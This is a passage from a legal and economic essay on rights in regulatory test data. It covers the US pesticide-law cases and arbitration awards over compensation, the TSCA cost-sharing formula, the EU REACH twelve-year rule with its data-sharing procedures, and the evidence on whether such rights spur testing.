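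O'Connor seems to have the stronger argument on publication. The majority did not dispute that no law had authorised EPA to publish the data. It relied mostly on the chance that Congress would change its mind, but that chance also existed between 1972 and 1978, and in 1978 Congress did change its mind. The majority's position on internal use is easier to defend because, as O'Connor acknowledged, the Trade Secrets Act probably did not cover such use. Still, the trial court had found that before October 1972 the government had registered only two competing products using Monsanto's data, and that Monsanto did not know about either beforehand.

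### Can arbitrators decide what the data are worth?

Monsanto also challenged FIFRA's arbitration system, but the Court declined to rule on it because no arbitrator had yet made a decision about Monsanto's data. The system came before the Court again a year later in *Thomas, Administrator, United States Environmental Protection Agency v. Union Carbide Agricultural Products* (1985). Thirteen large pesticide companies argued that the system violated Article III of the Constitution, which gives the judicial power of the United States to courts whose judges have life tenure and protected salaries. FIFRA lets private arbitrators decide how much one company owes another, with very little court review.

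One of the thirteen, Stauffer Chemical, had already been through an arbitration with PPG Industries. PPG had registered products containing two of Stauffer's active ingredients, butylate and EPTC, and the companies could not agree on a price for the data. The proceedings lasted many months and produced 2,700 pages of transcript. Stauffer claimed that the award, made in June 1983, was about $50 million too low, but it could not ask a court to review the amount. PPG also sued to have the award set aside.

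This time the Court was willing to decide the companies' challenge. In Monsanto's case, nobody could know whether a taking had occurred until an arbitrator had set the compensation. The companies now argued that arbitrators had no authority to decide at all, which would injure Stauffer even if the award had been generous.

All nine justices voted to reverse the trial court, which had ruled for the companies. O'Connor, writing this time for a majority of five, gave several reasons why arbitration was acceptable:

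- Congress had created the right to compensation. In 1982 the Court had stopped Congress from giving ordinary contract claims under state law to bankruptcy judges without life tenure, but a claim under FIFRA doesn't depend on state law.
- The payments were part of a public programme to protect health. Congress could have had EPA charge follow-on applicants a fee and used public money to subsidise the firms that did the tests. The 1978 system combined those two steps.
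- Follow-on applicants agree to arbitration when they offer to pay, and EPA can enforce the result by cancelling a registration, so the system hardly needs the courts.
- Some judicial review remained, including review of constitutional errors and of arbitrators who exceed their powers.

The second reason may matter most to anyone designing a similar right. The Supreme Court limited its holding to rights that are "closely integrated into a public regulatory scheme", and did not say that Congress could send any commercial dispute over data to arbitrators with so little review.

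Four justices agreed with the result but not with all of the reasoning. William Brennan, joined by Thurgood Marshall and Blackmun, preferred to base the decision on older cases about disputes that arise when the government runs its own programmes. John Paul Stevens thought the companies had no standing to sue EPA. FIFRA lets the agency use a study once the applicant has offered to pay, so in his view striking down the arbitration system would not have stopped EPA from using the companies' data.

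The Court did not resolve the companies' further argument that the "compensation" standard was so vague that Congress had in effect handed its lawmaking power to the arbitrators. It sent that argument back to the trial court, noting only that a vague term can take on meaning from a law's purpose and history.

### The law on the day of submission

Under the two decisions, the strength of a data right depends mostly on the law in force when the firm submits its data. Congress may grant exclusive use or compensation, but neither decision requires it to do so for future data. The Department of Justice gave food additives as an example of a system without such rights. Only the first company had to submit safety data, which the public could then read, and competitors could sell copies of the approved additive without seeking approval themselves.

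It is harder to say what would happen if Congress shortened an exclusive-use period that had already begun, for example by ending exclusive use of the 2018 studies in 2027 instead of 2030. The original data submitter could point out that it had an explicit promise, as Monsanto did between 1972 and 1978. But Monsanto also had a trade secret under state law, and in 1985 the Supreme Court wrote that firms submitting data with notice of the 1978 scheme "can claim no property interest under state law" in data subject to the compensation rule. The submitter would probably have to argue that the exclusive-use period is itself property, which the Court did not settle in either case.

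## How is the price of another firm's test data set?

The 1972 act was slightly more specific about compensation than FIFRA is today. It required a follow-on applicant to pay "reasonable compensation for producing the test data to be relied upon". In 1978 Congress deleted both "reasonable" and the phrase about producing the data, as the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia noted in *PPG Industries, Inc. v. Stauffer Chemical Co.* (1986). Congress also assigned disputes over the amount to private arbitrators instead of EPA.

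EPA had looked for a formula under the 1972 act and failed to find one. The court's opinion quotes the director of the agency's pesticide office, who told a House subcommittee in 1977, "We frankly don't know how to do it." The director said EPA had hired a consultant, who advised against setting a formula. EPA then proposed a couple of factors it might consider, but withdrew them after many objections.

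The formulators' trade association proposed a formula that year, according to *Determining Compensation for Subsequent Use of Test Data Under FIFRA*. The firms would start with either the cost of repeating the study or one and a half times its original cost, whichever was less, and split that sum in proportion to market share over five years. If a study had cost $1 million and would now cost $2 million to repeat, the starting sum would be $1.5 million, and an applicant with 20% of the market would owe $300,000. Congress did not adopt this formula or any other.

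### Cost or value

Under a cost-based standard, the follow-on applicant pays a share of what the tests cost. The firms can divide the cost equally (a per capita split) or in proportion to their market shares. For example, if one firm submitted the original data, the tests cost $10 million, and the applicant has 10% of the market, the applicant owes $5 million under an equal split but $1 million under a split by market share.

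Under a value-based standard, the applicant also pays for the time it saves. Repeating the tests and getting EPA's approval would delay its first sale by years, and relying on existing data lets it earn profits during that time. The large companies that invent pesticides argue that they had to wait for their own approvals, so a competitor that skips the wait should pay for doing so. These companies also pay for research on chemicals that never reach the market, and their trade association complained to Congress that competitors have "no obligations to support the failures". The association was arguing for exclusive use, but the point applies equally to compensation.

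Geoffrey Coil's *Determining Compensation for Subsequent Use of Test Data Under FIFRA* argues that compensation should be based on the cost of producing the data. According to a 1972 Senate report, fairness required firms to share that cost. In 1977 Senator Leahy, presenting the Senate's bill, said that it protected a firm's right to recover its "data generation costs". Coil's main argument concerns competition. Congress let applicants rely on existing data so that smaller firms could enter the market, but those firms gain nothing from this if they must pay as much as their own testing and the delay would have cost them. The Justice Department warned Congress in 1977 that compensation could become a way of "pricing data out of reach of small competing manufacturers".

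This is a good argument against charging an applicant everything it saves, but arbitrators could charge for part of the saving and still leave the applicant better off. The evidence of what Congress intended is also weaker than Coil suggests. The 1972 report explains wording that Congress later deleted, and Leahy was describing a bill that changed before it passed.

In *Ciba-Geigy v. Farmland Industries* (1980), EPA's Judge Harwood adopted the cost-based standard under the 1972 wording. He ruled that follow-on applicants owed only a share of the actual cost of the tests, and rejected a royalty for the time they had saved. The head of EPA upheld the decision in 1981. Harwood took the same view in 1982 in the only other case decided under the 1972 rules, between Union Carbide and Thompson-Hayward.

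### The butylate award

The first arbitrators to apply the 1978 law, in Stauffer's dispute with PPG, came to a different conclusion. Stauffer had sold butylate, a weedkiller for maize, since 1968, and its patent had expired in 1976. In June 1983 the arbitrators ordered PPG to make two kinds of payment:

- **Testing costs.** The arbitrators put the cost of the relevant tests at $2,930,000 in 1983 dollars. They left out data that Stauffer had submitted only before 1970 and tests that largely duplicated others. PPG owed half, or $1,465,000.
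- **Early entry.** The arbitrators found that PPG could start selling butylate some five years earlier than if it had not used Stauffer's data. For this it owed a royalty of 15 cents, adjusted for inflation, on every pound it sold from 1983 to 1992.

The arbitrators chose a royalty because the value of early entry was hard to predict. They expected PPG to sell about 47.25 million pounds in the first five years, which would bring Stauffer about $7.1 million at $0.15 a pound. If sales continued at the same rate, the royalty would come to about $14.2 million over ten years, before inflation. (From 1988, the number of pounds on which PPG owed royalties each year was capped at the number in its best year up to 1987.) Including half of the testing costs, PPG could expect to pay about $15.6 million, more than five times what the tests had cost.

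Coil calls the award a windfall and criticises the arbitrators for ignoring the history of the law. He also suspects they held two irrelevant facts against PPG. PPG was one of the country's largest chemical companies, and it had closely copied Stauffer's product labels, which it was free to do because Stauffer had not copyrighted them.

Another weakness in the arbitrators' reasoning is their claim that Stauffer lost profits when it had to delay its own sales of butylate. Stauffer first registered butylate in 1968, and the law gave it compensation only for data submitted after 1969. Tests from the 1970s cannot have delayed a product already on the market. The royalty therefore makes more sense as a charge for what PPG gained than as repayment of what Stauffer lost.

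PPG sued to have the award set aside, arguing that the arbitrators had ignored the cost-based standard and that this was misconduct, one of the few grounds for review. In June 1986 Judge Stanley Harris of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia rejected this argument because he found that the statute set no standard. He concluded that Congress had removed the 1972 wording on purpose and left experts to choose a formula case by case.

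That raised a question the Supreme Court had left open, whether Congress may hand over such a decision without setting any standard. Harris held that it may, because the arbitrators had no stake in the pesticide industry and Congress had only changed who administered an existing right to payment. His ruling did not cover PPG's claims that Stauffer had misled the arbitrators about the evidence.

Harris seems to have the better reading of the text, since it is hard to see why Congress would delete the words about producing the data if it wanted arbitrators to consider only production costs. But he did not endorse the value-based standard, and he would have had just as little reason to interfere if the arbitrators had awarded Stauffer $1,465,000 and no royalty.

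### Later disputes

In *FMC v. Tricon* (1985), two companies disagreed about defensive data on ethion, an insecticide. FIFRA says that firms share the "cost" of defensive data, so neither could claim a royalty for early entry. FMC wanted an equal split and Tricon wanted one based on market share. The arbitrators described both as opening positions in a negotiation and declined to choose between them, but they did offer some guidance:

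- The cost of the data should include inflation and interest.
- A split by market share should use expected future sales, because past sales can mislead if a company has transferred its registration. The forecast should cover at least the period over which firms in the industry normally write off such costs.
- Sales abroad should count if the foreign country accepts a US registration as sufficient.

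The two companies then settled.

A later dispute produced a much larger cost-based award. Griffin, a company in which DuPont held 51%, applied in 1996 to sell products containing the insecticide malathion, citing 118 of Cheminova's studies, and began selling them in 1998. The arbitration took about eighteen months, with eleven days of hearings and sixteen witnesses, and in June 2001 the arbitrators ordered Griffin to pay $13,264,090 plus interest. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia in *Cheminova A/S v. Griffin L.L.C.* (2002), they took the cost of the studies Griffin had relied on, adjusted it for inflation and split it almost equally between the two companies, which implies a total of roughly $27 million.

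Griffin had asked to pay less because it had a smaller market share. It also pointed out that a fire at a supplier's plant in Mexico had reduced its output. Cheminova replied that market share was irrelevant because Griffin had an equal opportunity to compete. The arbitrators largely agreed with Cheminova and divided the cost according to what they called market opportunity. For a firm with small sales, this can be much more expensive than a split by actual market share. Even without a royalty, Griffin owed almost as much as PPG had expected to pay for butylate, though inflation had since reduced the dollar's value.

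When Griffin did not pay, Cheminova asked the court to enforce the award. Griffin argued that the only penalty under FIFRA was for EPA to cancel its registration. The court disagreed, partly because cancellation would not get Cheminova any money and would come more than three years after Griffin had started selling its products. An original data submitter can therefore collect an award like any other court judgment. (In this case the judgment orders Griffin to pay $13,624,090, apparently because someone swapped two digits.)

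After an arbitration, Syngenta and Drexel divided the cost of data on the weedkiller atrazine by market share and agreed to split future costs the same way, according to Taft's *Sixth Circuit Limits Contractual Recovery of FIFRA "Data Compensation" Costs*. In the early 2000s EPA reviewed atrazine again, and Syngenta submitted 190 more studies. Drexel paid $1.5 million towards them and made three further payments after another arbitration. Leagle's *Syngenta Crop Protection, Inc. v. Drexel Chemical* (2009) records that Syngenta went to court during an arbitration that year over what the arbitrators were allowed to consider.

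Another company, Albaugh, had agreed to pay half of Drexel's future payments to Syngenta in return for the right to sell atrazine under Drexel's registration. Albaugh ended the contract when it received a bill for $750,000. Drexel sued, and in May 2016 a federal appeals court held that Albaugh owed half of what Drexel had paid before the contract ended, but nothing towards later payments. The court rejected Drexel's argument that its offers to pay Syngenta were irrevocable, partly because original data submitters often do not pursue companies that give up their registrations. The price an applicant ends up paying for the data may therefore depend on whether it stays in the market.

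Since the butylate award, arbitrators seem to have usually started with the cost of the tests, adjusted it for inflation and then argued about how to divide it. But this impression rests on very few cases, and in the ethion case the statute required cost sharing. FIFRA does not require awards to be published. The malathion award became public because Griffin refused to pay, and many details of the atrazine payments came out because Drexel sued Albaugh. The malathion opinion also mentions a 1987 award concerning the insecticide mevinphos, which a California court had enforced, but does not give the amount. Firms that settle or pay quietly leave no public record, so nobody outside the industry can tell how often a follow-on applicant agrees to pay for early entry.

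### A formula for industrial chemicals

The Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA), the general US law on industrial chemicals, has a simpler rule. When EPA requires several manufacturers to test the same chemical, it can exempt some of them to avoid duplicate tests. Section 4(c) entitles the firm that pays for the tests to "fair and equitable reimbursement" from the exempt firms. This right lasts five years after the firm submits the data, or as long as the data took to develop if that is longer. The period under FIFRA is fifteen years.

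If the firms cannot agree, EPA decides the amount. The statute tells the agency to consider the firms' market shares and how the payment would affect their competitive positions. EPA's regulations presume that the following formula is fair, and a firm that wants a different split has to argue for it:

payment = cost of the tests × (the firm's production volume ÷ total production volume)

If the tests cost $4 million, a firm that makes a quarter of the chemical pays $1 million. Imports count as production. Companies that only process the chemical usually owe nothing directly, because EPA assumes they already contribute through the prices they pay to manufacturers.

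Since 2016 EPA has been able to require tests by order, without first writing a regulation. Manufacturers that receive the same order often form a consortium and divide the cost by contract, so the formula is mostly a fallback. It is also easier to apply than anything EPA could have devised for valuing pesticide data, because it requires only invoices and production figures, not an estimate of what a competitor would have earned had it entered the market later.

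### Who tests first?

An equal split of the cost can still leave the firm that tests first worse off than the second. Suppose two firms could sell the same chemical, the tests cost $10 million, and there is a 50% chance that bad results will keep the chemical off the market. The first firm pays for the tests whatever the results. The second pays its $5 million share only if the results are good. On average, the first firm pays $10 million − 0.5 × $5 million = $7.5 million and the second pays $2.5 million, so each would rather wait for the other to test.

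To make their expected costs equal, the second firm would have to pay

C ÷ (2 × (1 − q))

where C is the cost of the tests and q is the chance of a bad result. At q = 0.5 it would pay the full $10 million, and at q = 0.2 it would pay $6.25 million. Arbitrators could therefore compensate the first firm for its risk by adding a premium to the cost, without estimating the value of early entry. The formulators' multiplier of one and a half could have worked as a crude premium of this kind, though only for studies that had become more expensive to repeat. Even the right premium would cover only the money spent on testing, not the firm's other losses from a bad result.

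A value-based standard makes waiting less attractive because the second firm has to pay for the time it saves. But if it must pay for all of that time, it may as well run its own tests, duplicating the first firm's work. The argument for a royalty is also weaker for new active ingredients, because the inventor has had ten years of exclusive use by the time a competitor can use the data without permission. Butylate was too old to qualify for exclusive use, so the royalty was the only reward of this kind that Stauffer could get from the data rules.

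Existing sellers cannot simply wait for one another's defensive data, so a cost-based standard is mostly adequate for pricing it, provided the firms include interest for whoever pays first.

Cost sharing can also encourage a firm to spend too much. If four firms split costs equally, a firm that commissions an extra $1 million study pays only $250,000, and its three competitors pay the rest. The firm might order a study of little value because the bill hurts its competitors more than itself, particularly if they have small sales. If costs were split by market share, a firm with 70% of sales would pay $700,000 and have much less reason to do this.

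A royalty for early entry increases with the time a competitor would need to repeat the tests, not with the amount spent on them. It therefore gives a firm no reason to choose an expensive laboratory, but it could make a three-year study worth more to its owner than a one-year study that cost the same and was equally informative.

Arbitrators can limit overspending by refusing to count unnecessary tests, as they did with Stauffer's duplicates. A follow-on applicant can also protect itself by citing only the studies it needs. The formulators' proposal would also have capped the starting sum at the cost of repeating the study. A firm that had paid $3 million for a study that any competent laboratory could repeat for $2 million would have had to bear the extra $1 million.

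## How does REACH combine twelve years of protection with compulsory sharing?

Under REACH, a follow-on applicant owes the original data submitter a share of what the tests cost, but nothing for the time it saves by not repeating them. FIFRA leaves arbitrators to decide whether the applicant must also pay for that time. The original submitter can claim its share for twelve years after filing a study, but it cannot withhold the study from a competitor that wants to register the same chemical.

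The European Chemicals Agency (ECHA), which runs the registration system, normally publishes summaries of many of these studies on its website, where anyone can read them for free. The studies still have a price because of a rule known as "no data, no market". A firm that makes or imports at least one tonne of a chemical a year must register it before selling it in the EU, and to do so it needs a right to use the study, which reading a competitor's results does not give it.

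According to ECHA's *Guidance on data sharing* (2022), a firm can start producing or importing a chemical three weeks after submitting its registration unless the agency objects. Registration is not a finding that the chemical is safe. The amount of data the firm needs depends mainly on its annual volume, with extra requirements at 10, 100 and 1,000 tonnes.

### What becomes free after twelve years?

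Under REACH's twelve-year rule, study summaries that a firm submitted in a registration at least twelve years earlier "can be used for the purposes of registration by another manufacturer or importer", according to REACH Online's *Article 25*.

The sentence covers summaries, not full study reports. A full report is the laboratory's complete account of its work, and it usually stays with the firm that paid for the study. ECHA receives a summary, which for the most important studies must be detailed enough for an expert to judge the work without the full report. During the twelve years, a follow-on applicant must lawfully possess the full report or have permission to refer to it. Afterwards, the applicant can rely on the summary without either, but has no right to a copy of the report. ECHA advises new registrants to check with the earlier registrant that the report is available.

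Free use also covers only registration under REACH. A firm that wants to use the same study to get a disinfectant approved, or to sell the chemical outside the EU, still has to negotiate with the owner. Even within REACH, it may owe a share of administrative costs, such as the cost of preparing the joint file.

The twelve years run from the date a firm files each summary, regardless of when the laboratory did the work. ECHA gives the example of a test from 1985. If a firm filed it that same year, under the law that preceded REACH, it became free in 1997, but if the firm waited until 2010, it became free only in 2022. If nobody has filed it, the twelve years have not begun. A firm that filed in 2010 could therefore still charge competitors in 2021 for a 36-year-old test. Payments under REACH cannot have been the reason for running that test, though they may have made its owner more willing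 to hand it over.

The submitter of a study has close to exclusive use of it for read-across, a method by which chemists can sometimes predict a chemical's properties from tests on a similar molecule. The duty to share applies only between firms registering the same chemical, so the study's owner can generally refuse access to a firm registering a similar one, or set its own price. After twelve years, anyone can use the study summary for read-across without permission.

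ECHA warns that some old summaries are too poor to meet current requirements, and the new registrant is responsible for whatever it submits. Even the industry's trade association, Cefic (2025), reports that authorities have found significant shortcomings in many registrations.

### Registering before the twelve years are up

Suppose three companies registered a solvent together in 2018, and a fourth wants to import 50 tonnes of it a year from December 2026. The fourth company must first send ECHA an inquiry identifying itself, the solvent and the tests it would otherwise have to run. ECHA replies with the contact details of the three registrants and of any other firms that have inquired, and indicates which summaries are more than twelve years old.

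The importer must ask the registrants for any study it needs that used vertebrate animals, such as rats or fish, and may not repeat it. For other studies, such as a mutation test in bacteria, the importer can either ask the registrants or run its own. The registrants must share both kinds on request.

REACH bans repeating vertebrate tests, so a registrant that needs the data cannot run the test again itself. Under FIFRA, the option of repeating a test limits what the original data submitter can charge. Without that limit, a submitter that could charge any price could keep competitors out of the market for twelve years. A law that bans repetition therefore also has to control the price in some way.

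REACH does this partly by requiring the data owner and the newcomer to "make every effort" to reach a fair agreement. ECHA expects both to answer questions within a reasonable time, explain their costs and look for alternatives when talks stall. They usually agree on a letter of access, which lets the newcomer refer to the full reports for stated purposes, often without receiving copies. ECHA recommends that the newcomer at least see the results it has paid for, because the newcomer is liable for the information in its registration. Buyers also need to check where a letter is valid, as UK firms found when they had to buy access again after Brexit.

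If the talks fail, the importer can take the dispute to ECHA, but must wait at least one month after receiving the registrants' names from the agency. Under Article 27, ECHA can then give the importer permission to refer to the studies, whether or not the registrants agree. Either side can appeal against ECHA's decision. ECHA does not set the price, but the registrants keep a claim to a share of their costs, which they can enforce in a national court. As under FIFRA, a disagreement about money need not keep the newcomer off the market, although under REACH it has to try negotiating first.

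ECHA lists five dispute decisions between 28 August 2023 and 9 January 2024, all in favour of the firm seeking data. Three concerned delay, including two in which the earlier registrants had taken too long to provide a draft agreement. Firms with weak cases may not bring them, so these results are weak evidence of how registrants usually behave. But delay is an obvious tactic for a company that must share its data and may not profit from doing so. Negotiations can be slow in any case. In a dispute over the chemical 3-phenylpropan-1-ol that later reached the ECHA Board of Appeal, the two companies had negotiated for a year.

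An original data submitter that does reach an agreement can ask ECHA to make the newcomer wait another four months after registering, and ECHA must grant the request. Those four months are the only head start REACH guarantees over a competitor with the same chemical, compared with ten years for a new active ingredient under FIFRA.

### How do the firms divide the cost?

Firms that register the same chemical normally submit their data jointly. One of them, the lead registrant, files the shared studies, and the others then add their own details. A firm can file some or all of its data separately if, for example, it disagrees with the others about which studies to use or joint submission would reveal commercially sensitive information. A firm that does this still belongs to the same registration and must share its own studies if another registrant asks.

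At first the firms had few detailed rules for dividing the bill. The European Commission, in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2016/9* (2016), acknowledged that data sharing had fallen short of expectations at the first two registration deadlines, and that small and medium-sized firms had suffered most. It introduced several requirements:

- The agreement must list the cost of each study and the data requirement that the study meets. It must also list and justify administrative costs.
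- A firm pays only for information that it needs for its own registration.
- The agreement must include a way to reimburse existing members when a new one joins.
- If the firms cannot agree on how to divide the costs, they pay equal shares.
- They must update their cost records every year and keep them for at least twelve years after the latest study submission.

Firms that already had an agreement in 2016 could unanimously waive the itemised list and the reimbursements. A newcomer can insist on both unless it has signed the waiver. According to ECHA, existing members may not charge a fee or demand a deposit before showing the newcomer their costs.

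In the solvent example, suppose the three registrants spent €240,000 on studies, €80,000 each. If the importer needs all the studies and the four split the cost equally, the importer pays €60,000. The three registrants get €20,000 back each, so all four have paid €60,000 each.

At 50 tonnes a year, however, the importer does not need the tests that REACH requires only from 100 tonnes. If these cost €60,000, it shares only the other €180,000. It would owe less still if one of the three had filed some of the remaining studies in an earlier registration in 2010, because those would now be free:

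| What the importer needs | Cost it shares | It pays | Each earlier firm gets back |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the studies | €240,000 | €60,000 | €20,000 |
| Only the studies for its volume | €180,000 | €45,000 | €15,000 |
| The same, but with €120,000 of them filed in 2010 | €60,000 | €15,000 | €5,000 |

Administrative costs would come on top.

Volume can make a much larger difference than this. In one of ECHA's examples, ten firms share a registration that cost €1.43 million. The five firms that handle more than 1,000 tonnes a year each pay €251,300, while the two that handle less than 100 tonnes each pay €10,550.

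A precise split by market share, like the one for atrazine, is harder to arrange under REACH because registrants are told not to exchange their sales volumes or market shares. Competitors could use those figures to fix prices. Registrants can use broad volume bands instead, or have an independent third party handle the exact figures.

ECHA lets firms value a study at either its original cost or the cost of repeating it, but it also insists that data sharing should not produce a profit. These positions are hard to reconcile when an old test has become much more expensive. ECHA mostly suggests using the cost of repeating a study when invoices are missing or when the study went beyond what the law required.

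### Who bears the risk?

The agreement can include a risk premium for the firm that tested first, if that firm can justify it. In ECHA's example, the premium is 10% of experimental costs, or €14,850 on a study costing €148,500. By the previous section's two-firm formula, 10% would make up for a failure rate of about 9%. However, ECHA describes the premium as covering the risk that a study of a difficult chemical produces no usable data, and does not discuss one for the risk that the study finds harm.

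That omission is easier to defend under REACH than it would be under FIFRA. A finding of harm does not normally stop a firm from registering a chemical, although the EU may restrict its use later. Other firms that register it still need the study and must pay for it. In the condition for when testing is profitable, the firm that ran the study can therefore earn the reward R even after an adverse result, as long as the chemical stays on the market.

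Sharing may also reduce the loss L a little. ECHA describes a manufacturer that labels its chemical as hazardous because of a study, while its competitor, which lacks the study, uses no such label. ECHA advises the competitor to ask for the study and both companies to consider applying the same label. Using the same label removes part of the competitive handicap that Wagner described. This benefit comes from sharing the data, not from the right to payment, and it does not reduce losses from lawsuits or from customers who switch to a different chemical.

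REACH does less to reduce the advantage of waiting. ECHA treats discounts for early registrants as discriminatory, and newcomers can challenge annual price increases above inflation unless existing members can justify them. A firm that registers late therefore pays roughly what an early one did, and after twelve years it pays nothing for the studies, but it loses sales while it waits. The solvent importer could save €45,000 by waiting until its competitors' studies become free in the spring of 2030, about three and a half years away. That would make sense only if it expected to earn less than about €13,000 a year from the solvent in the meantime.

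If ECHA demands another study from firms that have already registered a chemical, they have 90 days to agree on who will run it. If they don't agree, ECHA chooses, so the firms cannot avoid the test by waiting for one another. The others share the cost and receive the full report. A firm that has stopped making the chemical may still owe a share if the demand came from an official evaluation, so leaving the market is a less reliable way to avoid paying than it was for Albaugh in the atrazine dispute.

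### The first studies become free

The EU set three deadlines for registering chemicals that were already on the market:

| Deadline | Main group of chemicals, by annual volume per firm | Studies filed on that day become free |
|---|---|---|
| 30 November 2010 | 1,000 tonnes or more | 30 November 2022 |
| 31 May 2013 | 100 to 1,000 tonnes | 31 May 2025 |
| 31 May 2018 | 1 to 100 tonnes | 31 May 2030 |

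Some of the most hazardous chemicals had to meet the first deadline at lower volumes. Until 2018, firms with existing chemicals also followed separate sharing rules, in Articles 28 to 30. They notified ECHA in advance and then joined a forum with everyone else who planned to register the same chemical. Those rules have lapsed, and the inquiry and negotiation procedure in Articles 26 and 27 now applies to all chemicals.

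By December 2026 the studies from the first two deadlines were free to use. They probably include many of the most expensive, because REACH requires the most tests for chemicals sold in the largest volumes. But studies added to a registration later stay protected for longer. If ECHA found a gap in a 2010 registration and the firms filed another study in 2021, that study is protected until 2033. A newcomer may therefore get most of the data for free and still need a letter of access for the rest.

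Two consultancies that sell help with registration now use the free data as a selling point. Infraserv's *Register substances now* advertises cheaper registrations based on data that have passed the twelve-year mark. Denehurst's *REACH Opt-out dossiers* says that access to data from 2010 should be free, and suggests that new registrants check the price of newer data against the number of firms that share them. These pages don't show that many firms have used the free data.

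Firms have submitted fewer registrations since the 2018 deadline, according to a European Commission text on REACH fees. That deadline had forced existing sellers to register, so a decline was likely whether or not the old studies became free. Most firms with an interest in these chemicals had also probably bought access to the studies before then. The main beneficiaries of free access are likely to be firms that enter the market later, and perhaps firms that want to use the summaries for read-across.

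### Pesticides and biocides

The EU gives stronger rights in data on pesticides and on biocides, such as disinfectants and wood preservatives. Under its 2009 pesticide regulation, for ten years after a member state first authorises a product, or thirteen if the product is low-risk, it generally may not use a firm's protected studies to benefit a competitor without the firm's permission. The 2012 biocide regulation protects data for ten years after approval of an active substance that was already in use when the EU began its review, and for fifteen years if the substance is new. Both laws make an exception for vertebrate tests, which competitors may not repeat but can use if they pay. The review of older biocides has been slow, and VCI (2022), the German chemical industry's association, objected that data protection for many of them was due to end on 31 December 2025 under the law at the time.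 Rights under these laws are separate from those under REACH. Firms with pesticide or biocide data do not have to share them with REACH registrants, and VCI reports that companies often run two consortia for the same substance, one for each law.

### Should regulators reuse the data across laws?

This separation can leave one regulator without a study that another already has. *Regulation (EU) 2025/2455* (2025) requires ECHA to build a common platform for data that firms and authorities have submitted under the EU's chemicals laws. Authorities will have access to everything on it, including confidential information, but must respect the data's confidentiality markings. Companies and the public will see only what the law under which the data were submitted allows.

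So an authority that reviews a disinfectant could consult a study from a REACH registration, but that does not give a competitor the right to rely on the study for its own approval. Cefic asked for this distinction during the consultation on the law. It accepted that authorities should reuse industry data, but not in a way that helped a competitor enter the market without a right to refer to the data.

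The same regulation makes it harder to hide an unwelcome result. From late 2027, firms and laboratories must notify ECHA of the studies they commission to comply with EU chemicals laws. ECHA will keep the notifications confidential until the firm files the corresponding registration or application. If the firm then leaves out a study it had notified, authorities will know to ask for it. Member states must set penalties for firms that fail to notify, but those firms do not lose access to the market for that reason. EU food law is stricter, since failing to notify a study has consequences for the application itself.

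The notification duty can reveal only studies that someone has commissioned. It might even discourage some tests, as mandatory disclosure does in Polinsky and Shavell's model. This effect is probably small here, because the duty covers studies that firms commission to meet legal requirements, and firms have limited freedom to skip those studies.

Public bodies could also do some of the testing. The regulation establishes a data generation mechanism, under which ECHA, the Commission and the EU's food safety and environment agencies are expected to use measurements of chemicals in people's bodies in studies. A working paper from the Council of the European Union records that member states asked how the mechanism would fit with companies' responsibility to prove that their chemicals are safe. If an agency pays for a study, no firm has costs to recover from its competitors, and a manufacturer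 that fears the result cannot prevent the test by declining to fund it.

The Commission originally promised to propose a wider revision of REACH by the end of 2022. By that October, Chemical Watch (2022) expected the proposal no earlier than the following spring, but it did not appear then either. The plans included substantially more data requirements, and Chemical Watch doubted that either registrants or the regulation was ready for the resulting disputes over cost. Humane World for Animals opposes new requirements that would lead to more animal testing, including those for polymers and hormone-disrupting chemicals, but wants ECHA to make data sharing simpler.

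The Parliament and the Council must agree to any revision, so the present rules are likely to apply for some time. If the EU adds test requirements, each new study will have its own twelve-year protection period. A study summary filed in 2030 would be protected until 2042, even if every other study in the registration had been free to use for years.

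## Do rights in test data lead firms to test more?

To show that a data right works, one must find tests that firms would have skipped without it. Such tests are hard to identify under FIFRA and REACH because both laws require firms to test anyway. A company that submits a cancer study of a new weedkiller may gain ten years of exclusive use, but it could not have sold the weedkiller without the study. Ideally, one would compare firms that face the same testing requirement but have different rights in the results, but neither law makes that comparison easy.

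The kind of testing also matters, because a data right might lead firms to run more tests, better tests, or tests whose results they expect might hurt them. Most of the available evidence is about the number of tests or the number of products firms bring to market, and is little help in judging whether firms search harder for unfavorable results.

### New pesticides after 1978

One possible test is whether firms did more pesticide research after Congress created the present rights in 1978. The Supreme Court noted that Monsanto kept expanding its research, but much of that work had probably begun under the old rules, and nobody knows how much the company would have spent without the new rights.

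Counting new active ingredients across the industry would be better, but the numbers are small. A footnote in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* reports that companies introduced only ten new pesticides in 1974. If ten a year was the average and introductions were independent of one another, the annual count would usually fall between about four and sixteen. If the 1978 rights then raised the average by 20%, to twelve, researchers would need about 21 years of figures on each side of the change to have even odds of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level.

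Other things also changed over the 21 years. Pesticides took 14 to 22 years to develop, so most of those that firms started looking for after the 1978 law would have reached the market between 1992 and 2000. By then EPA was requiring more tests, and Congress changed the data rules again in 1996.

The 1978 law may not have made data rights stronger. From 1972 to 1978, the trade-secret exemption kept EPA from reusing most data without the owner's consent, and it had no time limit. Ten years of exclusive use was weaker protection. Firms may have expected Congress to close the trade-secret loophole, in which case the effective change in 1978 was smaller than the legal change.

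Exclusive use may also reward inventing pesticides more than testing them. The trial court in Monsanto's case found that developing a promising chemical typically cost $5 million to $15 million a year for several years, and that the average company screened and rejected 20,000 others for each one it marketed. By comparison, Monsanto had spent a little over $23.6 million on all the safety data it had submitted under FIFRA. If exclusive use led to more new pesticides, it would also lead to more safety tests, since each new product needs a set of them, but firms would not necessarily test any given product more thoroughly.

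The extra rights for minor uses that Congress added in 1996 would make a better test, because a firm can choose whether to add a small crop to its label. Exclusive use is extended by one year for every three minor uses, so if the extension influences firms, many should stop at exactly three, six or nine. The crops themselves give firms no reason to favor those numbers. Registrations for whole crop groups would blur the pattern somewhat. No published study seems to have looked for it.

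A simple count of minor uses before and after 1996 would be less convincing. US taxpayers also fund tests on small crops through a research programme called the IR-4 Project, so an increase could be due to public money. Also, the additional tests for a new crop mostly measure how much pesticide remains on the food. These tests are useful, but manufacturers would fear other tests more.

### Late and inadequate studies

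The evidence on defensive data is more direct. Most pesticide products on sale in the early 1990s contained active ingredients that EPA had registered using tests below current standards. Congress had told the agency to reassess all of these ingredients, a process called reregistration, and the manufacturers had to supply the missing studies. They had compensation rights in these studies for fifteen years but no right to exclusive use.

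*Regulating Pesticides*, Hornstein's 1993 report for the Administrative Conference of the United States (a federal body that studies how agencies work), describes how slowly EPA reregistered pesticides. Congress originally wanted the agency to finish by 1976. By 1988 it had reregistered only five of about 800 active ingredients. Congress then set a deadline of 1997, but in 1993 EPA projected that it might not finish until 2006.

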